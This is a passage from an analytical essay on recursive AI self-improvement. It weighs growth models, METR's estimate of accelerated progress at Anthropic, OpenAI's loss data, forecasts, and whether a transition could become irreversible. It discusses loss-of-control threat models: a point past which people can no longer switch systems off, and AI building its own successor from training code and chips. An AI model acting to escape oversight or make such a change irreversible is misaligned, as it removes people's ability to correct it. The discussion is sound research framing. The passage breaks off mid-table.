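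Suppose that a lucky discovery puts a laboratory 1 per cent ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and research is moving fast, the lead can grow to 1.2 per cent after one trip round the loop and 1.44 per cent after two. If the number is 0.8, the lead fades. The standard model is a special case of this. When capability is the logarithm of A, the gain is λ and the rate at which research gets harder is β, so the reproduction number is simply r. (Burtsev's paper uses the letters r and β for other quantities.)

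Burtsev simulated five cases that differ only in the strength of the feedback, to see how much it could matter. The scale puts present AI at 0, AGI at 0.5, artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI well beyond human ability, at 0.8, and the limit of current methods at 1. In the simulations, AGI arrives in 2050 without feedback, a date taken from surveys of experts, and an improvement in AI takes half a year to speed up research.

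| Burtsev's scenario | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary take-off | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The reproduction numbers come from Burtsev's formula, and the years come from simulations. None of these figures is a forecast, because Burtsev picked the strengths to produce different kinds of behaviour, and no data yet establish their actual values. The 72 years also depend on the assumption that progress becomes very slow near the limit of current methods, so feedback can save a lot of time. Still, the table shows that feedback can have a modest effect on when AGI arrives and a far larger one on how long people have between AGI and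 ASI.

It also shows that crossing 1 matters less than it sounds. Smooth scaling never comes near 1 but still brings ASI forward by 22 years. The weakly self-amplifying case peaks just above 1, and slightly weaker feedback would have kept it just below 1 with nearly the same dates.

Growth changes smoothly as the reproduction number crosses 1. Just below 1, a small lead shrinks very slowly, and just above 1 it grows very slowly. At 1.1, with half a year for each trip round the loop, a lead takes more than three and a half years to double, however much research the laboratory does. Fast progress is not a reliable sign of self-amplification, because more people, money or chips can speed up research without changing the reproduction number.

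The number may not stay above 1 after crossing it. In the weakly self-amplifying case, it drops back below 1 well before AGI, as improvements become harder to find. AI keeps the ability it gained in the meantime, so it stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A new method of building AI could then make more improvements possible and start another self-amplifying period, so there might be several turning points.

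It can also be hard to say who has crossed the threshold, because two laboratories can be self-amplifying together when neither would be alone. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and each improvement at one also leads to an average of 0.4 improvements at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. One improvement then leads to 1.1 in total, those lead to 1.21 in the next round, and so on.

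Burtsev simulated this with three laboratories that exchange ideas freely. Each one starts below 1, but together they get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, although they do 20 per cent less research than in the basic model. Three closed laboratories, whose leader starts at exactly 1, take 6.1 years. Burtsev also chose the strength of the links, so the comparison doesn't prove that open research would be faster. It does show that an industry could reach the turning point even if no company in it had reached it alone.

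### Growth towards infinity

When r stays above 1 in the standard model, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the example with r at 1.5, A would become infinite after about 46 months. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth of this kind, which is much stricter than its ordinary meaning of years of progress packed into months. Such growth is the closest the mathematics comes to a definite date. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, is not sure that anyone in the field thinks A would really become infinite. People who use such equations normally expect them to fit only for a while, just as the equation for exponential growth stops fitting when a population runs out of food. But Ord shows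 that growth would have to do much more than accelerate even to head towards an asymptote.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite at a finite date. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant. If a quantity A increases each year in proportion to A × log A, its doubling time keeps getting shorter forever, but A is still finite on any given date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed a little more as the total rose, because they learned from one another. Ord concedes that in smooth equations like Jones's, only a narrow range of formulas produces this kind of growth.

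It becomes the normal result once the model allows for generation time, the time each trip round the loop takes. An improvement does nothing for AI research until it is part of a working successor. AI therefore improves in steps, whereas the standard equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps with the next. If each trip takes at least three months, at most 15 trips fit into the 46 months of the example. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't be infinite by then, however large the steps are.

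Ord proves that growth becomes infinite if and only if A rises above every limit as the trips continue for ever, and the times for all those trips add up to a finite total. Trips of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, meet the second condition because they add up to one year. Trips of one year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, do not meet it, because they shrink towards zero too slowly and their total grows without end.

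Whether A reaches infinity in a finite time depends almost entirely on how long each round of self-improvement takes. If the rounds shorten fast enough, A could get there even by rising the same amount each time. If every round takes equally long, A would never get there, even if it rose by its own square each time.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which each improvement comes sooner than the last. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on them do the work needed for the next doubling. They think twice as fast, so they need one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and if the pattern continues, the computers reach infinite speed four years after the start.

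Real loops probably can't keep shortening like this. Ord's examples take seconds for AI that redesigns the software around a model, months for better training methods, and decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. The slower ones all seem to have a minimum length.

With a minimum generation time, Ord thinks, growth would most likely go through several phases. It first speeds up as AI replaces slow human steps and the generation time falls. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth becomes steadily exponential, at a much faster rate than before. Eventually AI approaches some limit and progress levels off. The turning point would then be a period of acceleration that ends by itself, possibly at a speed that people could not keep up with.

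Ord adds that nobody could confirm or rule out an approaching asymptote by measuring growth for a while without making strong assumptions about the equation. Whether the total time is finite depends on how the loop behaves at every level, including those nobody has reached. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the month after would be faster than exponential, but if that pattern continued there would be no asymptote.

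Even whether progress is "faster than exponential" depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained Elo points, the usual chess rating, at a roughly steady rate, which means their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. Another measure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, could go to infinity just because AI had stopped making mistakes on tasks of that type, even if it still lacked other abilities that people have.

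### Two rival criteria

Two other papers from 2026 look for the threshold in what a machine can change rather than in the rate of progress. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) starts from a coding agent that repeatedly revises its own work. If the quality of its work has a fixed maximum, the total gain from all the rounds can't exceed the distance to that maximum, so the gain per round must shrink towards zero. The agent can escape this limit only if the set of changes it can make keeps growing.

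The three compare such an agent to a craftsman whose hands stay the same while the workshop changes. The hands are the trained model, and the workshop, or "scaffold", is the software around it, including its tools, tests and instructions. Without any retraining, an agent might write a tool for running tests and keep it for later rounds, which would allow repairs that it previously couldn't check. The model would still eventually limit how much the agent could improve, but improvement might speed up before then.

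This is a hypothesis, and the evidence from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues doesn't settle it. They gave agents up to four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs. For the stronger of two Claude models, the average gain from each further round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, where 1 is a perfect score. But the agent stopped working on a bug once its fix passed the tests, so the later rounds had fewer bugs left to fix, and harder ones. In 401 programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code also tended to fall as a session went on. The same thing happened in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, so it may simply be how people and machines edit code. The researchers propose testing the hypothesis directly by keeping the model fixed and adding tools one at a time, but they have not run that experiment.

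Even if they are right, their criterion distinguishes improvement that continues from improvement that stops, not fast improvement from slow. An agent that gained the same amount in every round would keep improving without accelerating. In the standard model with r at 0.75, improvement also has no ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A growing set of possible changes seems necessary for lasting acceleration, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun.

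Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the threshold lies in a machine's knowledge of itself. They take the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who began studying in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. He thought there must be a "critical size" below which a machine can only build simpler machines. Above it, each can build a more complex one, and the process "can become explosive". His solution was a machine that carries its own blueprint, builds a new machine from it, and then gives the new machine a copy of the blueprint.

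For AI, Zhang and colleagues replace the blueprint with a description that a program can run. The program simulates its own behaviour for a limited time, judges the result and writes a modified version of itself. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. In the formal model, the first such program is decisive because its successors can inherit the ability as long as the changes leave its core working. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that only a system with such a self-description can keep improving itself without human help. This condition is a more exact version of Minsky's requirement that a self-improving program understand how it solves problems.

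Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that present AI models meet this condition. Models can often tell whether they know the answer to a question, and sometimes predict their own behaviour, but they are unreliable at finding their own mistakes. There is also no established evidence that they can inspect and control the numbers that make them up. Zhang and colleagues call this limited self-knowledge "quasi-introspection".

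This criterion is weak because AI companies already improve their models by trial and error, without anything like a full understanding of them. An AI system could build a successor the same way. It would need access to the training code, data and chips, which all lie outside the model, but it wouldn't need a complete description of itself. Self-knowledge might make trial and error more efficient, and it may be essential for a program that rewrites itself as it runs, but it seems too strict a requirement for the loop Burtsev describes, in which people and AI build each new model together. The formal result also doesn't guarantee that any of the changes are improvements.

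### Which of these would be a moment

Price's warning is about something people could miss, so the moment must have a date, and what people do before that date must matter. AI's level of ability doesn't provide a single date, because AI overtakes people at different tasks in different years, and the year in which it "matches" researchers depends on which tasks someone counts and how much they will pay for computing power.

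There is still one good reason to expect a jump. Human work that AI cannot speed up limits the total gain. Engineers who spend half their time on code, for example, can at most double their output, even if AI makes the coding instant. If the work AI cannot speed up shrinks to 2 per cent of a project, AI can make the project up to 50 times faster, and at 1 per cent up to 100 times. Each percentage point automated adds more speed than the one before, and the last few add by far the most, so steady automation could produce a sudden acceleration when the last human tasks disappear. How sudden would depend on whether the supply of computing power had become the main limit by then.

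The point where the loop becomes self-amplifying is exactly defined, but nothing noticeable happens there, and the loop can cross back. An asymptote has an exact date, but a real process would leave the curve before reaching it. The set of possible changes has to keep growing for that criterion to hold, although a company could at least record the day it first let an agent rewrite its own tools. Of the criteria for the loop itself, only the introspection threshold is crossed once and for all, and only in the formal model. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the real change would be sharp or gradual.

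That leaves the point of no return, which is a moment by definition and is what the image of Pandora's box is about. The growth equations include efficiency, labour and computing power, but nothing that represents whether people can still switch a system off. They can help estimate how much would change while people decided what to do. Suppose a company needs three months to notice a problem and agree on a response. In the example with r at 1.5, AI gets through half a doubling in that time at the start, and nearly two by the tenth doubling.

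## Whether the feedback would be strong enough

The growth equations show what would happen for each value of r, but finding the right value takes evidence. Chan and colleagues name four things that could prevent runaway acceleration in AI research: improvements get harder to find, experiments use up computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some steps take a long time however many researchers there are. Until recently, people could judge these obstacles only by extrapolating from past progress. In November 2026, METR estimated how much progress had sped up at Anthropic and OpenAI.

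### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback could stay strong for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he treats the prediction of a runaway loop as an extraordinary claim, because machines would have to keep improving at an accelerating rate through many rounds, and he finds little evidence for it. Much of his case is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also doubts that machines become more intelligent in proportion to their computing power. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to improve at a steady rate.

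The chip figures are weaker evidence against a loop than they look. If a technology improves at a steady pace while research effort grows, the extra effort must only be making up for ideas getting harder to find. In the standard model, r is then the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so r was about 5. People did the research, so denser chips didn't supply more researchers in proportion. If they had, progress would have run away even though ideas got much harder to find.

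Thorstad's doubt about intelligence is harder to answer, because estimates of r for AI usually measure efficiency, and a thousand mediocre researchers may not equal one brilliant one. If each doubling of efficiency adds only a little ability, the estimates are too high. Chan and colleagues point out that they could also be too low, because many software improvements make a model more capable as well as more efficient, and a more capable researcher might achieve more than any number of copies of the old one.

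Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the standard model to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They measured progress by how much less computing power software needs each year to reach the same performance. Epoch AI had estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given ability had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of roughly six months for both training and running efficiency. They compared this with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1.

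Progress in AI algorithms so far may have been lucky. Eth and Davidson also cite a study of computer algorithms in general. It found that nearly half of the algorithm families it covered had hardly improved on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every year or faster.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r more formally in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different authors who had published in each subfield. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped, and the estimate of r will be wrong if the number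 of those people grew at a different rate.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. On that assumption, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

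A λ of 1.40 is well above the usual maximum of 1, and means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6. One likely reason it is so high is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias r upwards. The following table keeps their starting pace and varies the other assumptions to show how much they matter.

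| Case | λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times faster | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average used by Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | About 17 months | About 370-fold |
| Same r, but researchers duplicate work | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | About 37 months | About a million-fold |
| Labour is only half of what research needs | 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | Never, as each doubling takes 24 per cent longer | None |

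The first two cases have the same r, so progress accelerates in both, but the second takes twice as long and needs software to become a million times as efficient on the same chips. Nobody knows whether that is physically possible.

In one respect the 17 months may be too long, because the calculation leaves out the sudden increase in labour once automation is complete. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. On those figures OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than present models. OpenAI would also have to divert the chips from serving customers and running experiments.

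### Computing power and data

A company with millions of AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips for their experiments. If experiments matter as much as labour, holding the number of experiments fixed halves r, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, below the threshold.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If that requirement halves each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The number of experiments then grows as fast as the AI workforce, and r returns to its full value.

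That reply works only if small experiments remain informative. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examines this issue. If a useful experiment always needs 1 per cent of the computing power of the largest training run, a company can run a hundred experiments with the computing power of that run. More efficient software doesn't change that number, because it improves both equally. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow with the largest models. If experiments can stay small, computing power is a much weaker obstacle.

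Nobody has settled which of these is true. Some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, and others become valuable only in large ones. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more when training uses a lot of computing power than when it uses little. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI could help them do it better.

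Evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. If the best models don't require ever larger training runs, experiments may not have to grow either. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can use less computing power for the final training run and still not have enough chips for the experiments that lead up to it.

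Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for models that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly overcome the shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research better than biology, where a model may have to wait for a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

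### Tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time

Human work that AI cannot speed up limits the pace of research, but the limit rises as the human share of the work shrinks. If that share halves every year, the limit doubles every year, so progress can keep accelerating even though some human work always remains. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled both software and hardware and found that automation could in principle produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks, as long as it advances fast enough in both.

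Nobody has good data on which tasks AI will take longest to automate or how much those tasks matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that in late 2026 AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. But researchers there described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

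Training runs are a different problem, because adding researchers does not shorten them. If every new generation needs a three-month run, at most five generations fit into the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate. A 370-fold gain would then require each generation to be more than three times as efficient as the one before. At the present pace, efficiency improves about 1.6-fold in three months.

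A company can get round this in two ways. It can keep improving a model after its main training, with further rounds of practice on tasks or better software around it. It can also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the training. If software becomes four times as efficient, a company can halve the length of a run and still get twice as much out of it. However, gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach could go.

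Even without training runs, some research must be done in sequence. A team that needs the result of one experiment before it can design the next gains little from a thousand extra colleagues. The economist Philip Trammell studied this limit in *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite it when they warn that economists have tested the standard model only on technologies that improved by a few per cent a year, and that the model may not hold for enormous amounts of labour. Making AI think faster would help more here than running more copies of it, but the experiments would still take as long as the hardware needed to run them.

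### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids much of this theory, because any bottlenecks that already matter should show up in the actual rate of progress. A small team spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying test results for released and unreleased models and data on staff and computing power, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

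The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the score rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

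Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The scores also come mostly from well-defined tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work.

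METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These conclusions rest mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including details of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the parts that matter most to the Pandora's box argument.

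Research labour is only one of the things that drive progress, so a large gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in progress. A doubling of progress is therefore a bigger change than it may sound for a company where AI writes most of the code. An earlier outside piece, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall progress only about 1.15 times faster.

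In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) does this calculation in reverse. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Progress in AI comes from training compute and better algorithms. If compute grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Better algorithms in turn come from labour and experiments. If those matter equally and experiments didn't speed up, labour must have increased by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day.

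This is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR's (2026) trial with software developers was also hard to interpret, because developers were choosing which tasks to include and some no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. Kwa (2026) argues from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. That argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

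### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but a company also needs computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips in proportion. In a model where labour matters slightly more than experiments, this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

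Tadepalli infers from the incentive that Anthropic supplied extra chips, but has no data showing that it did. If the inference is right, AI was still the reason for the purchase, but the software loop on its own is weaker than METR's 80 per cent suggests, because it would depend on chips that somebody has to make and pay for.

A second explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method that had already sped up a rival. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers, to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to this method. AI agents were then too weak to be the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun that year, nostalgebraist (2024)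 later responded to METR's assessment by looking at each company separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist argues that if AI's help with research had caused a further acceleration, the whole field should have sped up twice and be moving about four times as fast as before, which it isn't.

This is a serious objection, and it fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all companies together. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It claims that AI explains most of the speed a year later, when a one-off gain from a new training method might have been expected to wear off. But OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted, so the fact that Anthropic's lasted doesn't settle the matter. The evidence that might settle it is redacted.

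The scores could also reflect one unusually large step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the scores fitted well only if progress after the jump was also faster, at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Some acceleration is therefore likely on any of these readings, though it may be well short of a doubling, and AI may account for only part of it.

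### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a narrower measure, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are, so lower is better. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

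Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the right next piece of code rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and 17 per cent a year after it. The usual scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a much larger increase in computing power.

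The timing fits the idea that AI had begun to speed up research, but it also has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it completed around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied all the ideas it had saved up and then used chips that had been waiting for a larger run, the loss would have fallen suddenly without any help from AI.

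Loss and ability also don't always improve together. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In 2026 the opposite happened, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but general capability scores didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they use long answers.

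METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the feedback premise better than the loss record does. It covers what models can do, and METR had access to information about the cause. The loss record shows a more dramatic change, but its cause is less certain, and 13 models are a small sample for fitting two lines and a break.

### Why fast progress is not enough

Even if AI's help has doubled the pace of progress, the loop need not be self-amplifying. Suppose that growth in chips and staff would advance AI by one step a year without feedback, and that each step helps research enough to produce another half step. That half step produces a quarter step, and so on, for a total of two steps a year. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without feedback, but the recursive reproduction number is only 0.5. If the number of chips and staff stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down.

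With a reproduction number of 0.8, the same sum gives five steps a year, and with 0.9 it gives ten. The total grows without limit only when the number reaches 1. A loop halfway to that threshold would eventually double the pace, so a doubled pace is consistent with the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop was still below the threshold in 2026. Chan and colleagues also think it was below the threshold, but that productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level needed to reach it.

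The example assumes that the feedback's strength stays constant, but at Anthropic it is probably rising. Cotra points out that the tenfold gain in labour would have to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the company can't hire fast enough to compensate. A steady doubled pace would therefore be a sign that AI was contributing more every month. It still wouldn't be a sign of self-amplification, because growth in chips would account for part of the pace.

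A self-amplifying loop should produce repeated acceleration, but Epoch AI did not find this in the public record when it compared several curves with four measures of AI capability. On the three measures that had sped up, two separate straight lines predicted the data better than the other curves, including a hyperbola, which heads towards an asymptote. The data looked more like one change of pace than continuous acceleration. But these measures can't rule out a loop just above the threshold, which would take years to look different from one just below it.

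Companies could narrow the uncertainty quickly. Chan and colleagues ask for figures on how companies divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Better still, a company could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and measure how much slower progress is for the teams with fewer chips. That would directly test whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, which determines whether r is nearer to 1.4 or 0.7.

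### Forecasts

Some people who follow the field closely have brought their forecasts forward. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica.

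Simple extrapolations predict progress that is at least as fast. Mowshowitz quotes one by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year if the company's automation figures stay on their present curve. Chan and colleagues extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and tentatively expect AI to handle research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. All of these assume that nothing gets in the way, so they are only as credible as the argument that the four bottlenecks won't slow progress.

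The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's likely date is at least a decade later than Patel's, but a 20 per cent chance within about two years is high for someone on the sceptical side.

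The recent record gives some reason to distrust slow forecasts, just as Good's record gives some reason to distrust fast ones. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who studies the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that range, although its lower figure for the whole field is only slightly above it.

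## Why the change might be permanent, and why it might be harmful

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI might outgrow human researchers, but the date alone doesn't make the change dangerous. The argument also depends on its third and fourth premises, that people could not later reverse the result and that it would be bad for them by default. Neither premise implies the other. The Black Death was a disaster that killed about a third of Europe's people, but Europe recovered. Writing has probably changed human life permanently, and hardly anyone would want to undo it.

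In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's people but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Survivors of a catastrophic event can learn from the mistake and build better safeguards, but there is no second attempt after an existential one. The Pandora's box argument therefore depends heavily on whether the change would be permanent.

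### What makes a change hard to undo

A change is irreversible when nothing people can still do would restore what they have lost, at least at a price they could pay. This makes irreversibility a matter of degree. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a paper on AI's environmental risks, uses the term "path dependence" when an earlier choice makes the alternatives more expensive, and "lock-in" when it puts them out of reach. (An irreversible step also uses up the option of waiting, a point that *Metis AI* (2026) takes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck.)

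People can't deliberately unlearn a published discovery. The methods behind today's AI models are in thousands of papers, so they would still be available to new companies if governments closed every existing one. But knowing how to do something doesn't make a person able to do it, just as very few of the many physics students who can explain how a nuclear bomb works could get the uranium to build one.

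A company that runs a model only on its own servers can correct it, restrict it, or switch it off for everyone at once. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can download them, and the company can't recall the copies. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safety measures. Newer models make old copies less important, but the old copies keep their abilities.

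Competition can preserve a change that every competitor would prefer to undo. A company that gives up AI agents falls behind those that keep them. Part of this pressure comes from what people expect of one another. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the classic example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, if each AI company expects its rivals to carry on regardless, each will carry on and so confirm what the others expected. An agreement that each side could check might stop such a race, as a credible guarantee can stop a bank run.

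Loss of control leaves nobody in a position to reverse the change, whereas knowledge, copies and competition only make reversal difficult. This can happen without any machine resisting. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) gives the example of an automated system that manages congestion. The longer it runs, the more the authorities rely on it, and the more its own decisions shape the data that engineers use to retune it. After a while, switching it off is not enough to restore the earlier state, because people would also have to reset policies, reconfigure signals and recalibrate sensors.

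In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call such a loss permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of getting it back. Handing decisions to AI is not enough by itself, since people may keep the right to overrule the AI and the ability to replace it.

### Technologies that people gave up

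The history of technology includes several cases of successful restraint. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered engineers to dismantle them, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and told the public about the programme in 1993.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Two chemists warned of this in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

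There is still no confirmed case of a cloned person, although scientists near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned using the method to make a human baby, but the bans have gaps. The United States has no federal law against it, and a 2005 United Nations declaration is not binding.

| Technology | What happened to the knowledge | What people could recall or destroy | Cost of holding back |
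|---|---|---|---|
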